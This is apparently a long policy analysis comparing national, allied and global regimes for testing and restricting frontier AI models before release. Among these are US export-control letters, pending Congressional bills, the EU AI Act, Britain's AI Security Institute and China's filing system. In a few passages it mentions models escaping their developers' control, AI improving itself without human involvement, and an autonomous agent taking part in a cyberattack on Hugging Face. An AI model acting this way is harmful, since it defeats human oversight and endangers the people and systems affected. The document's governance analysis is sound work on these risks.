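On 15 November, six days after the Paris meeting, the United States and nine other governments signed a declaration to protect the technologies and infrastructure behind AI. They signed it in San Francisco, where Helberg had convened members of Pax Silica. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists the other signatories as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Japan and the United Kingdom signed both this declaration and the Paris text within a week.

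The San Francisco Declaration sets out a common way to identify sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and communications systems. Its signatories also proposed five working groups, including one on "pro-innovation" policy and one on security and resilience. The State Department gave as its reason that no country could secure the foundations of the AI era alone, and the Paris signatories made a similar point about the risks of frontier models.

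The San Francisco text isn't much firmer than the Paris one. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), published by Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet, notes that the text leaves open how the governments will carry out their commitments. The State Department announced a $250 million fund for Pax Silica in March, but the outlet could not establish how much of it Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. The United States is evidently willing to sign vague, non-binding texts with allies, so vagueness can't be what kept it out of the Paris Declaration.

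The subject matter is a more likely reason. In June, 35 countries signed a statement at a Pax Silica summit that called for "pro-innovation regulation". The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains nothing about testing models before release. Helberg said at the time that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". Yet The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that at the same event he defended a "very careful, deliberate approach to managing the release of our most advanced models", which he said was meant to keep friends and partners from being attacked or compromised. So the administration accepts restrictions on models and justifies them as protection for allies, but it wants to manage them itself. Those friends and partners had no access to Fable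 5 that day, and they might have wanted a say in how Washington protected them.

Dependence probably explains more of the difference than ideology does. The United States needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to get advanced chips, so it has to ask for cooperation. It can build frontier models, and test them imperfectly, without foreign help. If this is right, allies will get more from Washington by becoming hard to replace as testers than by signing more declarations.

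It also matters whose companies bear the restrictions. Pax Silica asks its members to guard technology against outsiders, and it helps American firms sell abroad. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Helberg said one aim is that "American-led systems are the global default". But a linked review would give foreign officials a say in how American companies test their products, and perhaps in when they release them. Secrecy is another obstacle, though a less convincing one for a country like Britain, which already shares intelligence with the United States.

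Pax Silica could in principle take on model review. Its definition of sensitive technologies includes software and knowledge whose theft would give an adversary a military advantage. The parameters of a frontier model seem to fit that definition. The working group on security and resilience could discuss how members test such models, and the administration wouldn't have to sign anything that looked like global governance. The working group on "pro-innovation" policy might well resist the idea.

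This route would also make it harder to bring in China. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories "an exclusive small circle" that is politicising and blockading the AI supply chain. The newspaper has an obvious interest in describing them this way, but Beijing is still unlikely to join a group that many see as a way to limit its power. The Paris Declaration would be easier for China to sign. Allies that want to link their reviews may therefore have to choose between building on a group that Washington already leads and one that Beijing could conceivably join.

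## The case for a common international standard that includes China

Others doubt that any agreement without China is worth much. They want one standard for testing frontier models in every country whose developers can build them, which in practice means the United States and China above all. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UN's scientific panel on AI showing that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China roughly 15%. China's share is larger than that of all the remaining countries combined.

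Someone who wants help making a pathogen needs only one model that will give it. If the United States and its allies test every model their own companies build, that person can look for an untested one elsewhere. David Sacks used the race with China as an argument against an American review, but supporters of a common standard see it as a reason to include China, because neither country would fall behind if both held their models back for testing.

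A review that gives a hospital time to patch its software helps the hospital even if China reviews nothing. The claim that only a complete standard is worth having is therefore too strong if taken literally. It fits better where there is nothing to patch, as with biological weapons.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an appeal for international oversight that contains three requests.

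1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
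3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution, which could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

The request to companies includes the word "mandatory", which is odd because only a government can compel a company to run a test. The second request is for governments to coordinate standards, but it doesn't include passing laws. The proposed institution could call a meeting about a dangerous model, but the text gives it no power to stop a release.

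The "existing mechanisms" are also limited. All 193 UN members could take part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, but Tanner and colleagues report that the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The UN's scientific panel has a three-year remit, and its co-chairs make no policy recommendations because they think doing so would politicise the evidence. A body that set standards and verified compliance would be almost entirely new.

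Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had signed the Call at its launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) and listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as missing. France reportedly joined within two days, and the Call remains open to other leaders.

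The signatories' geographical spread is impressive and much wider than the Paris Declaration's. But the United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers, did not sign, so the signatories were largely asking for tests of models that companies in other countries build. They have some influence as customers, and the Commission enforces European law on companies that sell in Europe. Without those two countries, though, the Call requests the complete standard but does not begin to establish it.

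### Proposals to the Security Council

Two days after the launch, the United States rejected a new global structure at a UN Security Council meeting. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what the experts and executives invited to the meeting proposed.

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, told the Council that no single country can contain the risks of frontier AI, including catastrophic misuse, the concentration of power and loss of control over AI systems. He asked governments for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report one, and agreements to promote technical methods that make AI safe by design. Without a common definition, a country could report no incidents only because it counted them differently.

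Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build systems unless they can provide strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. He wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn one another about new vulnerabilities.

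Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed three areas for cooperation:

1. Narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.
2. Systems of evaluation and verification, with which states could assess what frontier models can do and check that others are keeping their commitments.
3. Common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, together with a system for notifying other countries of AI incidents that matter for global security.

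The first area requires the least of governments, since most have already renounced biological weapons by treaty. Verification, the second area, requires far more. If China promised not to release a model above some level of capability, American officials would want to examine Chinese models before believing it, and Chinese officials would want to examine American ones. Work in the third area could begin without that access, because two countries can run the same test on their own models and report the results. Others would have to trust the reports until verification was in place.

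Altman and Amodei have commercial reasons to want global standards, though that doesn't make their proposals wrong. Such standards would also bind their Chinese competitors and could spare their own companies a different test in every market.

Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. He was more worried about the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He told the Council that an autonomous AI agent had been involved in a cyberattack on his company in July, and he suggested making companies share the full record of what such agents do. He also wanted wider use of open-source tools. A global standard that pushed developers towards closed models could worsen the concentration he described.

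The report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, contains nothing from China's own representatives at the meeting. Beijing's preferences are clearer from the organisation it is building. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's Asia-Pacific summit. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026, and that its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation, with no obvious role in checking models before release. So "including China" could mean that China joins a standard others write or, which Washington would find much harder to accept, that others join a Chinese organisation and try to add testing to its work.

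### Britain's plan for the G20

The G20 looks like a more practical place to start than the UN. It has only 19 countries plus the European Union and the African Union, and the United States and China are both members. Britain takes over the presidency for 2027. In September its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly that he would put AI at the centre of that presidency and seek "a common set of global principles and standards" (B.T., *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder*, 2026, translated from Danish). He had already offered Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026).

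The plan became more specific on 30 November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) names the intended agreement the Manchester Compact and sets out four "guardrails". AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

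Only the guardrail on independent checks comes close to a review, and it does not specify who the experts would be or whether they would see a model before its release. The AI Security Institute is to supply some of these details. Burnham promised that it would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami in December. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could help governments that have no testers of their own.

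Burnham's main worry was that AI may soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. A review timed to a public release could miss this, because a developer can use a new model internally to build the next one long before releasing either. To address this danger, the standards will have to cover internal use as well.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight. This order makes some sense, because a British law passed now might conflict with whatever the G20 agrees. But it also means Britain will ask other governments to adopt safeguards it has not yet made compulsory itself.

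The United States is a more serious obstacle. On 1 September, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that a White House official had said Washington would press G20 members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. Burnham's guardrails don't require a new body, so a text on standards alone might avoid this objection. But the G20 works by consensus, so the Trump administration could still weaken the text until it commits nobody to anything.

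Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs both the United States and China on board. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of an analysis by Politico, adds a tight timetable and disagreements within the British government as further obstacles. The summary compares Burnham with Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to rally rich countries behind stronger financial regulation after the crash of 2008. Brown had an advantage because the crisis had already happened and had cost nearly every member money. The Greek headline calls Burnham's project a "coalition of the willing". If China or the United States stays out, Britain will have produced another partial agreement, much like the one in Paris.

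### An international agency that watches national rules

Supporters of a common standard also have to explain who would enforce it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), the Cambridge researcher Belfield proposes leaving enforcement to national governments and having an international agency check on them. The agency would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

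Each country would begin with its own rules for models trained with more than about 10²⁶ computing operations, roughly five times his figure for GPT-4. Companies would start with fairly light duties, which would tighten over the years:

1. Training. A company tells its government before it starts a very large training run. Later it must also submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually it may need approval.
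2. Security. The company reports how it protects the model from theft, and the government gradually sets stricter requirements. Belfield noted that no company at the time reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute.
3. Data centres. Auditors receive anonymous reports on how much the chips are in use. They might send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, since a chip that answers late may be busy with a training run that nobody declared. Inspections could follow.
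4. Release. The company shares its own safety tests, and independent bodies such as the AI safety institutes then run theirs. In time, regulators could refuse to authorise a release until the company adds safeguards or retrains the model.

The American review resembles an early version of the release stage. Belfield's rules would start before training, so they would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

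The agency would grow in five phases. Governments would run their first evaluations of frontier models, develop the network of safety institutes, and use the regular AI summits to agree on safeguards. The agency would then begin monitoring whether countries complied, and finally try out audits and inspections of data centres. It would also promote research and help countries share the benefits of AI. Sharing the benefits matters for a standard meant to cover everyone. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the UN dialogue in Geneva, governments were the only group that ranked building countries' own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

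To give countries a reason to join, Belfield proposed a separate agreement on chips. A country could import advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified its rules. A registry would give each of these chips a unique identity, and inspectors would randomly check where the chips had gone.

Like O'Keefe, Belfield relied on the few companies that can make such chips, and pointed out that their supply chain is more concentrated than the one for nuclear materials. He also said that the plan assumes progress will keep depending on enormous amounts of computing power. Better algorithms, or training spread over many smaller sites, would weaken the plan. The H200 sales to China that Washington has already authorised also weaken it.

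China would probably join this arrangement late. The agency was to grow out of a network made up of the United States and its allies and partners, though Belfield noted that China had committed to creating its own institute. His plan starts with an allied standard and works towards a common one, so its supporters need not reject the Paris Declaration, but they do have to explain why Beijing would accept inspectors from an agency its rivals had designed.

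### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) relies more on trade. States would set up an International AI Organization and agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI. Each state would write the standards into its own law and supervise its own companies. The organisation would then examine each state's supervision and certify the whole jurisdiction, leaving individual companies and models to the national regulator. The plan borrows partly from existing bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

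Certified states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions. The organisation could require a state to adopt both restrictions before certifying it, so each new member would make staying out more costly for the rest.

A country that can make its own chips and has no interest in Belfield's offer may still want to sell cars to Europe and Japan. If its carmakers design those cars with AI from uncertified developers, they lose those customers until their government adopts the standards. If enough large markets take part, certification therefore gives them leverage over an exporter like China that chip controls alone do not.

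Customs officers would have trouble applying the rule, though. They can't tell from a finished car which model helped design its brakes, and as companies use AI for more of their ordinary work, almost every product could fall under the ban. The ban would also be hard to enforce against the United States. If Washington refused certification, members would have to turn away many American goods, and probably American software. Most would rather make an exception, which would give China a good reason to demand one too.

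### How far Washington and Beijing agree

Both designs would be more plausible if the two governments already wanted to prevent the same disasters. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) republished from Forbes, argues that they do. It identifies four shared concerns: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or nuclear command systems, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. The piece promotes a report, due three days later, that called for a global compact on these risks, so it is likely to emphasize the similarities.

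The best evidence for a common standard that includes China is US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark to CNBC in May that Washington and Beijing would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. This is plausible common ground, since neither government gains if a terrorist gets such a model. But it is narrower than it looks, because both governments may well want powerful cyber tools for themselves, and a country can help keep such tools from terrorists without showing its rival how it tests them.

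The piece also finds agreement on which models to examine, citing a Chinese standards framework, a South Korean decree and an American draft bill that all use a threshold of around 10²⁶ operations. But the American text is only a discussion draft, and the review that Washington runs depends on a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, so the Chinese government can't compare it with anything. The piece suggests a common range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, but the top of that range is ten times the bottom. If two countries set their thresholds at opposite ends, a model in between would be covered in one and exempt in the other.

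The piece considers testing before release the strongest point of agreement, but the American evidence is again thin because the June order covers only one of the four risks. Tanner and colleagues add that the order's voluntary framework gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond identifying covered models. China has its own pre-release rules, which serve other purposes as well.

The diplomatic record is less encouraging. The United States sent a senior adviser to the Geneva dialogue, who spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth, while China was recruiting members for its own organisation. In February 2025 China signed a summit declaration in Paris on inclusive and sustainable AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign, as DW (2025) reported. In November 2026 Britain signed the new Paris text on evaluating frontier models, and China did not. Two declarations prove little, but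 they are consistent with China being more comfortable with texts about access and development than with those about outside evaluation.

Technical cooperation may be easier than diplomacy. In July the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations around the world to pool their benchmarks and methods for evaluating models. American and Chinese testers could compare methods, such as those for measuring how much a model helps with biological weapons, without exchanging models. On this evidence, Amodei's narrow agreements are within reach and some common tests may be too, but there is little sign that either government would let the other verify its results.

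### Where the three positions part

Supporters of a national review, an allied review and a common standard can all agree that someone should test dangerous models. They disagree about what governments can realistically do together, mainly because they answer four questions differently.

1. Legal power. Can each government deliver what it promises? A national review needs only American authority. Allies that want to test jointly need a right to see the model, or a developer willing to show it to them. Under a common standard, governments would have to compel their own companies and admit foreign inspectors.
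2. Procedure. Can several governments fit their tests into a period that developers will tolerate, and trust one another's results? Those who prefer a national review expect delay and leaks. The other two camps think common methods could prevent most of the delay, though testers would still have to protect their secrets.
3. Reliable access. Will American models remain available to a partner that cooperates? The allied approach depends on this most, because a partner has little reason to build its system around Washington's if another letter like the one in June can cut it off overnight.
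4. Models left outside. How much protection is left if a capable developer, particularly one that releases open-weight models, never joins? If the answer is very little, the case for waiting for China is strong. If an incomplete arrangement still buys useful time to repair systems, allies have good reason to start without it.

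## What each government has the legal power to promise

Governments often can't carry out what they agree to, though all three positions assume they can. A British minister could promise Washington a joint review of every new American model, but no British law would oblige a developer to hand one over. An American official can force a model off the market in an afternoon, but can't guarantee that the next administration will keep an arrangement with London. The value of a government's promise depends on what the government can require before a model's release, who makes the decision, and how easily a successor could reverse it.

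### American discretion

The June order rests on the president's signature, so Trump or a later president could revoke it the same way. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 order, which required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to hand over the results of their safety tests. Attitudes outside government have shifted too. CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes in *Toward a Federal Framework* that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models in 2023.

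The power to block a release comes from export-control rules, which an administration can rewrite. Biden's diffusion rule would have added the parameters of advanced models to the list of controlled items. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the Trump administration had dropped that rule, so Lutnick had no list entry that fitted Fable 5 and sent a letter instead.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls that letter "standardless" and says it rested on contested technical facts and personality conflicts. Anthropic was already fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court when the letter arrived. The same month, Dario Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if third-party assessment showed unacceptable risks, with safeguards against political favouritism. A company can get only limited help from the courts, because the 2018 export-control statute exempts most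 of the department's decisions from ordinary judicial review. It can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

So the US government has great power to act but little ability to make binding promises to an ally. The Commerce Secretary could agree to consult the British government before sending another such letter, but no law would require him or his successor to do so.

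### The bills before Congress

A statute would last longer, since repealing one normally takes both chambers of Congress and the president. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals as of early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

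The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see it as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Independent verification organisations, rather than government staff, would examine the models.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes further. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal use and release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. None of the other proposals deals as directly with companies using their models to build the next ones.

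The drawback is that most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. If Congress passed it in spring 2027, most of its requirements would not apply until autumn 2028.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Representative Lori Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) details the July version, which shows how an American power to block could work with legal safeguards.

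Under that version, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe meant at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also had to contribute materially to the catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

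The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment that would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days. The two orders in sequence could hold a model back for about four and a half months before the Secretary had to make a fresh finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

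The July version also made this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Foreign governments have good reason to watch whether that clause survives, because it would prevent the Commerce Department from sending another sudden letter on those grounds. It might not prevent a letter on other grounds. The June letter relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users, and an official worried about Chinese distillation would not have to cite catastrophic risk.

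The Center for American Progress wants similar limits. Its proposal would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, but only with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

It is hard to say whether any of this will pass. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

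A signed law could also conflict with the First Amendment. If the courts treat a model's parameters or output as speech, requiring a company to get permission before publishing them would be a prior restraint, which American courts presume unconstitutional. The government would probably need to set clear criteria, decide promptly and allow judicial review, and it would have to justify each refusal. The July FRONTIER Act has most of these safeguards. A general licensing requirement like the one in the MONITOR Act would be easier to challenge, at least until its procedures are clear.

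### What California already requires

In the United States, some states have binding rules on frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and a report on each new frontier model no later than the day they release it. Developers must tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's parameters, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act sets a deadline of about 72 hours, according to GCSP.

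*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

California cannot stop a model's release, though. In 2024 its legislature passed a bill that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. As a state, it also cannot sign a treaty. But when California requires a company to publish a report, officials in Tokyo can read it without an agreement or a security clearance. Such a report may be more useful to a foreign government than a federal review whose results it never sees.

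State laws have also survived repeated attempts to override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* contrasts that moratorium with the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft that would have overridden only state laws on model development, and only for three years. The July FRONTIER Act would still have stopped states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. By December, none of the three leading bills would have overridden stronger state laws. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act, which she is co-sponsoring, "a floor – not a ceiling".

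### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers the whole life of a frontier model but has no approval stage. It puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The European Commission defines systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

EU law presumes that a model belongs in the class with the heaviest duties once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold, based on its performance, use and risks (EY, 2025). A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the EU's heaviest duties but not under California's law.

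The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission may learn of a model months before an American review window opens. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size.

However, notification gives the Commission only information about the model, not the model itself. The developer does the testing, which must include trying to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

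A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 details how companies can comply with the law. Signatories agree to send the AI Office a report on a new model's risks and safeguards by the time the model goes on the market. If the full report isn't ready, they can send a shorter one first and finish the full one within 15 working days after launch. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in some other way. The AI Office can therefore expect documents around the time of launch, but it has no routine opportunity to test the model first.

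The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from the developer. If the documents aren't enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself and require access, including to source code. Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows it to ask the developer to comply with its basic obligations, reduce a risk when there is serious and well-supported concern about it, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The AI Office may try a structured dialogue first.

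The Commission can fine a company that ignores its requests up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. Companies can challenge these fines in the EU's courts.

The Commission can't delay a release by withholding approval, because the Act doesn't require any and sets no waiting period. Whether it could use Article 93 against an unreleased model is less certain. A company can only withdraw or recall a model already on the market, but an order to "restrict the making available" of a model might cover one about to be released. The Commission would also need good evidence early, and it gets much of its evidence at launch. The company itself is more likely to cause a delay, since it may hold a model back from Europe until its lawyers are satisfied. Even a successful order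 would apply only to the EU market.

A future European Commission cannot repeal the EU AI Act on its own, because any change needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. Parliament and the governments did amend the Act in July 2026, through a package known as the Digital Omnibus. But amendments take months of public negotiation, so other governments would at least have warning of a change.

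### The United Kingdom

Britain has some of the best government testers, but they have almost no legal powers. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No statute gives it the right to see a model, sets a deadline for developers to hand one over, or lets a minister stop a release because of what AISI finds.

There is a reasonable case for relying on developers' consent instead. A company may be more willing to show an unfinished model to testers who can't penalize it for flaws, and it has its own reasons to want weaknesses in its safeguards found before launch. The arrangement is weakest when a developer is in a hurry or its own government objects to sharing the model, because AISI cannot require access.

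Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The government has not yet introduced a bill and now wants an international agreement first. A short statute giving AISI the right to access models before release would fill the largest gap, even without a power to block them. But it would affect an American developer only through its British business, so a company that disliked the terms could keep a new model out of Britain and release it everywhere else.

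AISI has no founding statute, so a later government could close it or change its purpose without a vote in Parliament. Ministers already changed its focus in February 2025, when they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not concentrate on bias or freedom of speech.

### China's assessment and filing

China already requires companies to clear a new AI service with the government before offering it to the public. The rules, which seven agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued in 2023, cover generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes nearly every public chatbot. The company must carry out a security assessment and file its service with the authorities. Officials can test the model themselves, ask for changes or refuse the application. The CAC publishes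 the names of services that have completed the process, hundreds so far, but not their assessments.

A 2024 technical document, since replaced by a national standard, explains what the assessment involves. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state or damaging the country's image. The others are discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and inaccuracy in services that need high reliability.

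The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering these risks and tests the model on a sample. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. On two further sets of questions, the model must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

Content control and safety testing are therefore parts of one procedure, and a company must satisfy the CAC on both. None of the five groups covers help with making pathogens or a model escaping control, so a chatbot with dangerous biological capabilities could pass. A chatbot could also fail for accurately describing the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

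Newer Chinese work is closer to what American and British testers do. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, covers loss of control and misuse in making weapons. GCSP reports that Chinese frameworks call for rapid reporting of serious incidents, and that the Shanghai AI Lab, working with the consultancy Concordia AI, requires tests for extreme-risk capabilities before release. But these are frameworks and standards, and there is little sign that the CAC makes frontier-risk testing a condition of filing.

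The filing rules also apply to services for the public in mainland China. They don't clearly cover a company that posts a model's parameters online for anyone to download, which is how most foreigners get Chinese models. Because the leading American developers don't offer their models in mainland China, the CAC has little occasion to review them.

China's leaders don't face an election that could bring in a government with other priorities. But the 2023 rules are officially "interim", and the agencies can rewrite them without the legislature's approval. A company can in theory challenge a decision under general administrative law, but a Chinese court would be unlikely to overrule the CAC on political content.

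### Japan, South Korea and Singapore

South Korea's AI Framework Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the EU's law than anything in Japan or Singapore. According to GCSP, its implementing decree identifies high-performance systems by a mix of computing power, capability and social impact, with 10²⁶ operations as the reference point. Developers must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and report the results to the science ministry, but they don't need approval to release a model. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it fines anyone. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 lets the government investigate problems and give guidance but contains no penalties. Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks and testing tools. All three countries have a government-backed AI safety institute, so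 they could more easily contribute testers to a joint review than enforcement powers.

### The rules side by side

This table covers only the rules in force, and leaves out the bills in Congress.

| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Timing | Power to block | Appeal | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Classified cyber benchmark | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners; voluntary | Yes, through export controls | None in the order; narrow court review of export decisions | Framework and threshold both secret |
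| California | More than 10²⁶ operations | Company's report due by the day of release | No | State courts, if the state seeks a penalty | Company frameworks and model reports are public |
| European Union | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Notice within two weeks; risk report around launch under the code | No prior approval; Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall | EU courts | List of covered models; most detailed reports confidential |
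| United Kingdom | Agreement with the developer | Whatever the two sides agree | No | Not applicable | Some test results |
| China | Public service that could influence opinion | Before public launch | Yes, by refusing the filing | General administrative law | List of filed services |
| South Korea | About 10²⁶ operations plus other criteria | Throughout the system's life | No prior approval | Courts | No general duty to publish test results |
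| Japan and Singapore | No fixed trigger | No fixed time | No | Not applicable | Mainly official guidance |

The United States and China have the strongest powers to block frontier models but publish the least about how they use those powers. Partners would therefore find it hardest to check whether these two governments were keeping a promise.

### Differences of form and of purpose

Some of these differences arose from how the rules happened to be drafted, while others reflect what a government wants. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the government would change the rule if it could do so easily. British ministers would probably be glad to give AISI a right to see models, but the Chinese leadership would not drop political content from its assessment, because controlling that content is one of the main reasons the assessment exists.

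Democracies also differ in their purposes. Washington's review is meant to protect national security while keeping the American lead over China. The EU Act is a law for a single market, and the model risks it covers include harm to public health and fundamental rights. Britain wants to understand the models and stay on good terms with the companies that make them. These aims overlap a good deal, but they can lead governments to run different tests or draw different conclusions from the same test.

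Sharing results is the loosest degree of matching, and the obstacles to it are mostly legal and fairly small. The EU Act already lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. AISI and CAISI would each need to respect their agreements with developers.

Finding the right counterpart is the harder problem. The NSA holds the American benchmark. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the AI Office is a market regulator and not part of any intelligence service. The NSA might prefer to talk to French or German intelligence agencies, in which case the AI Office, which can act against a model, could be the last to hear of a problem.

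A shared review window and joint testing also fail mainly for legal reasons. Neither Britain nor the EU gives its testers a right to access every new model before release, so both need the developer's agreement. The AI Office can appoint independent experts to carry out its evaluations, and nothing obvious prevents it from choosing people from AISI. But it can compel an evaluation only when documents are insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk, so it can't require routine tests of every model. Governments could fix this through legislation if they wanted to.

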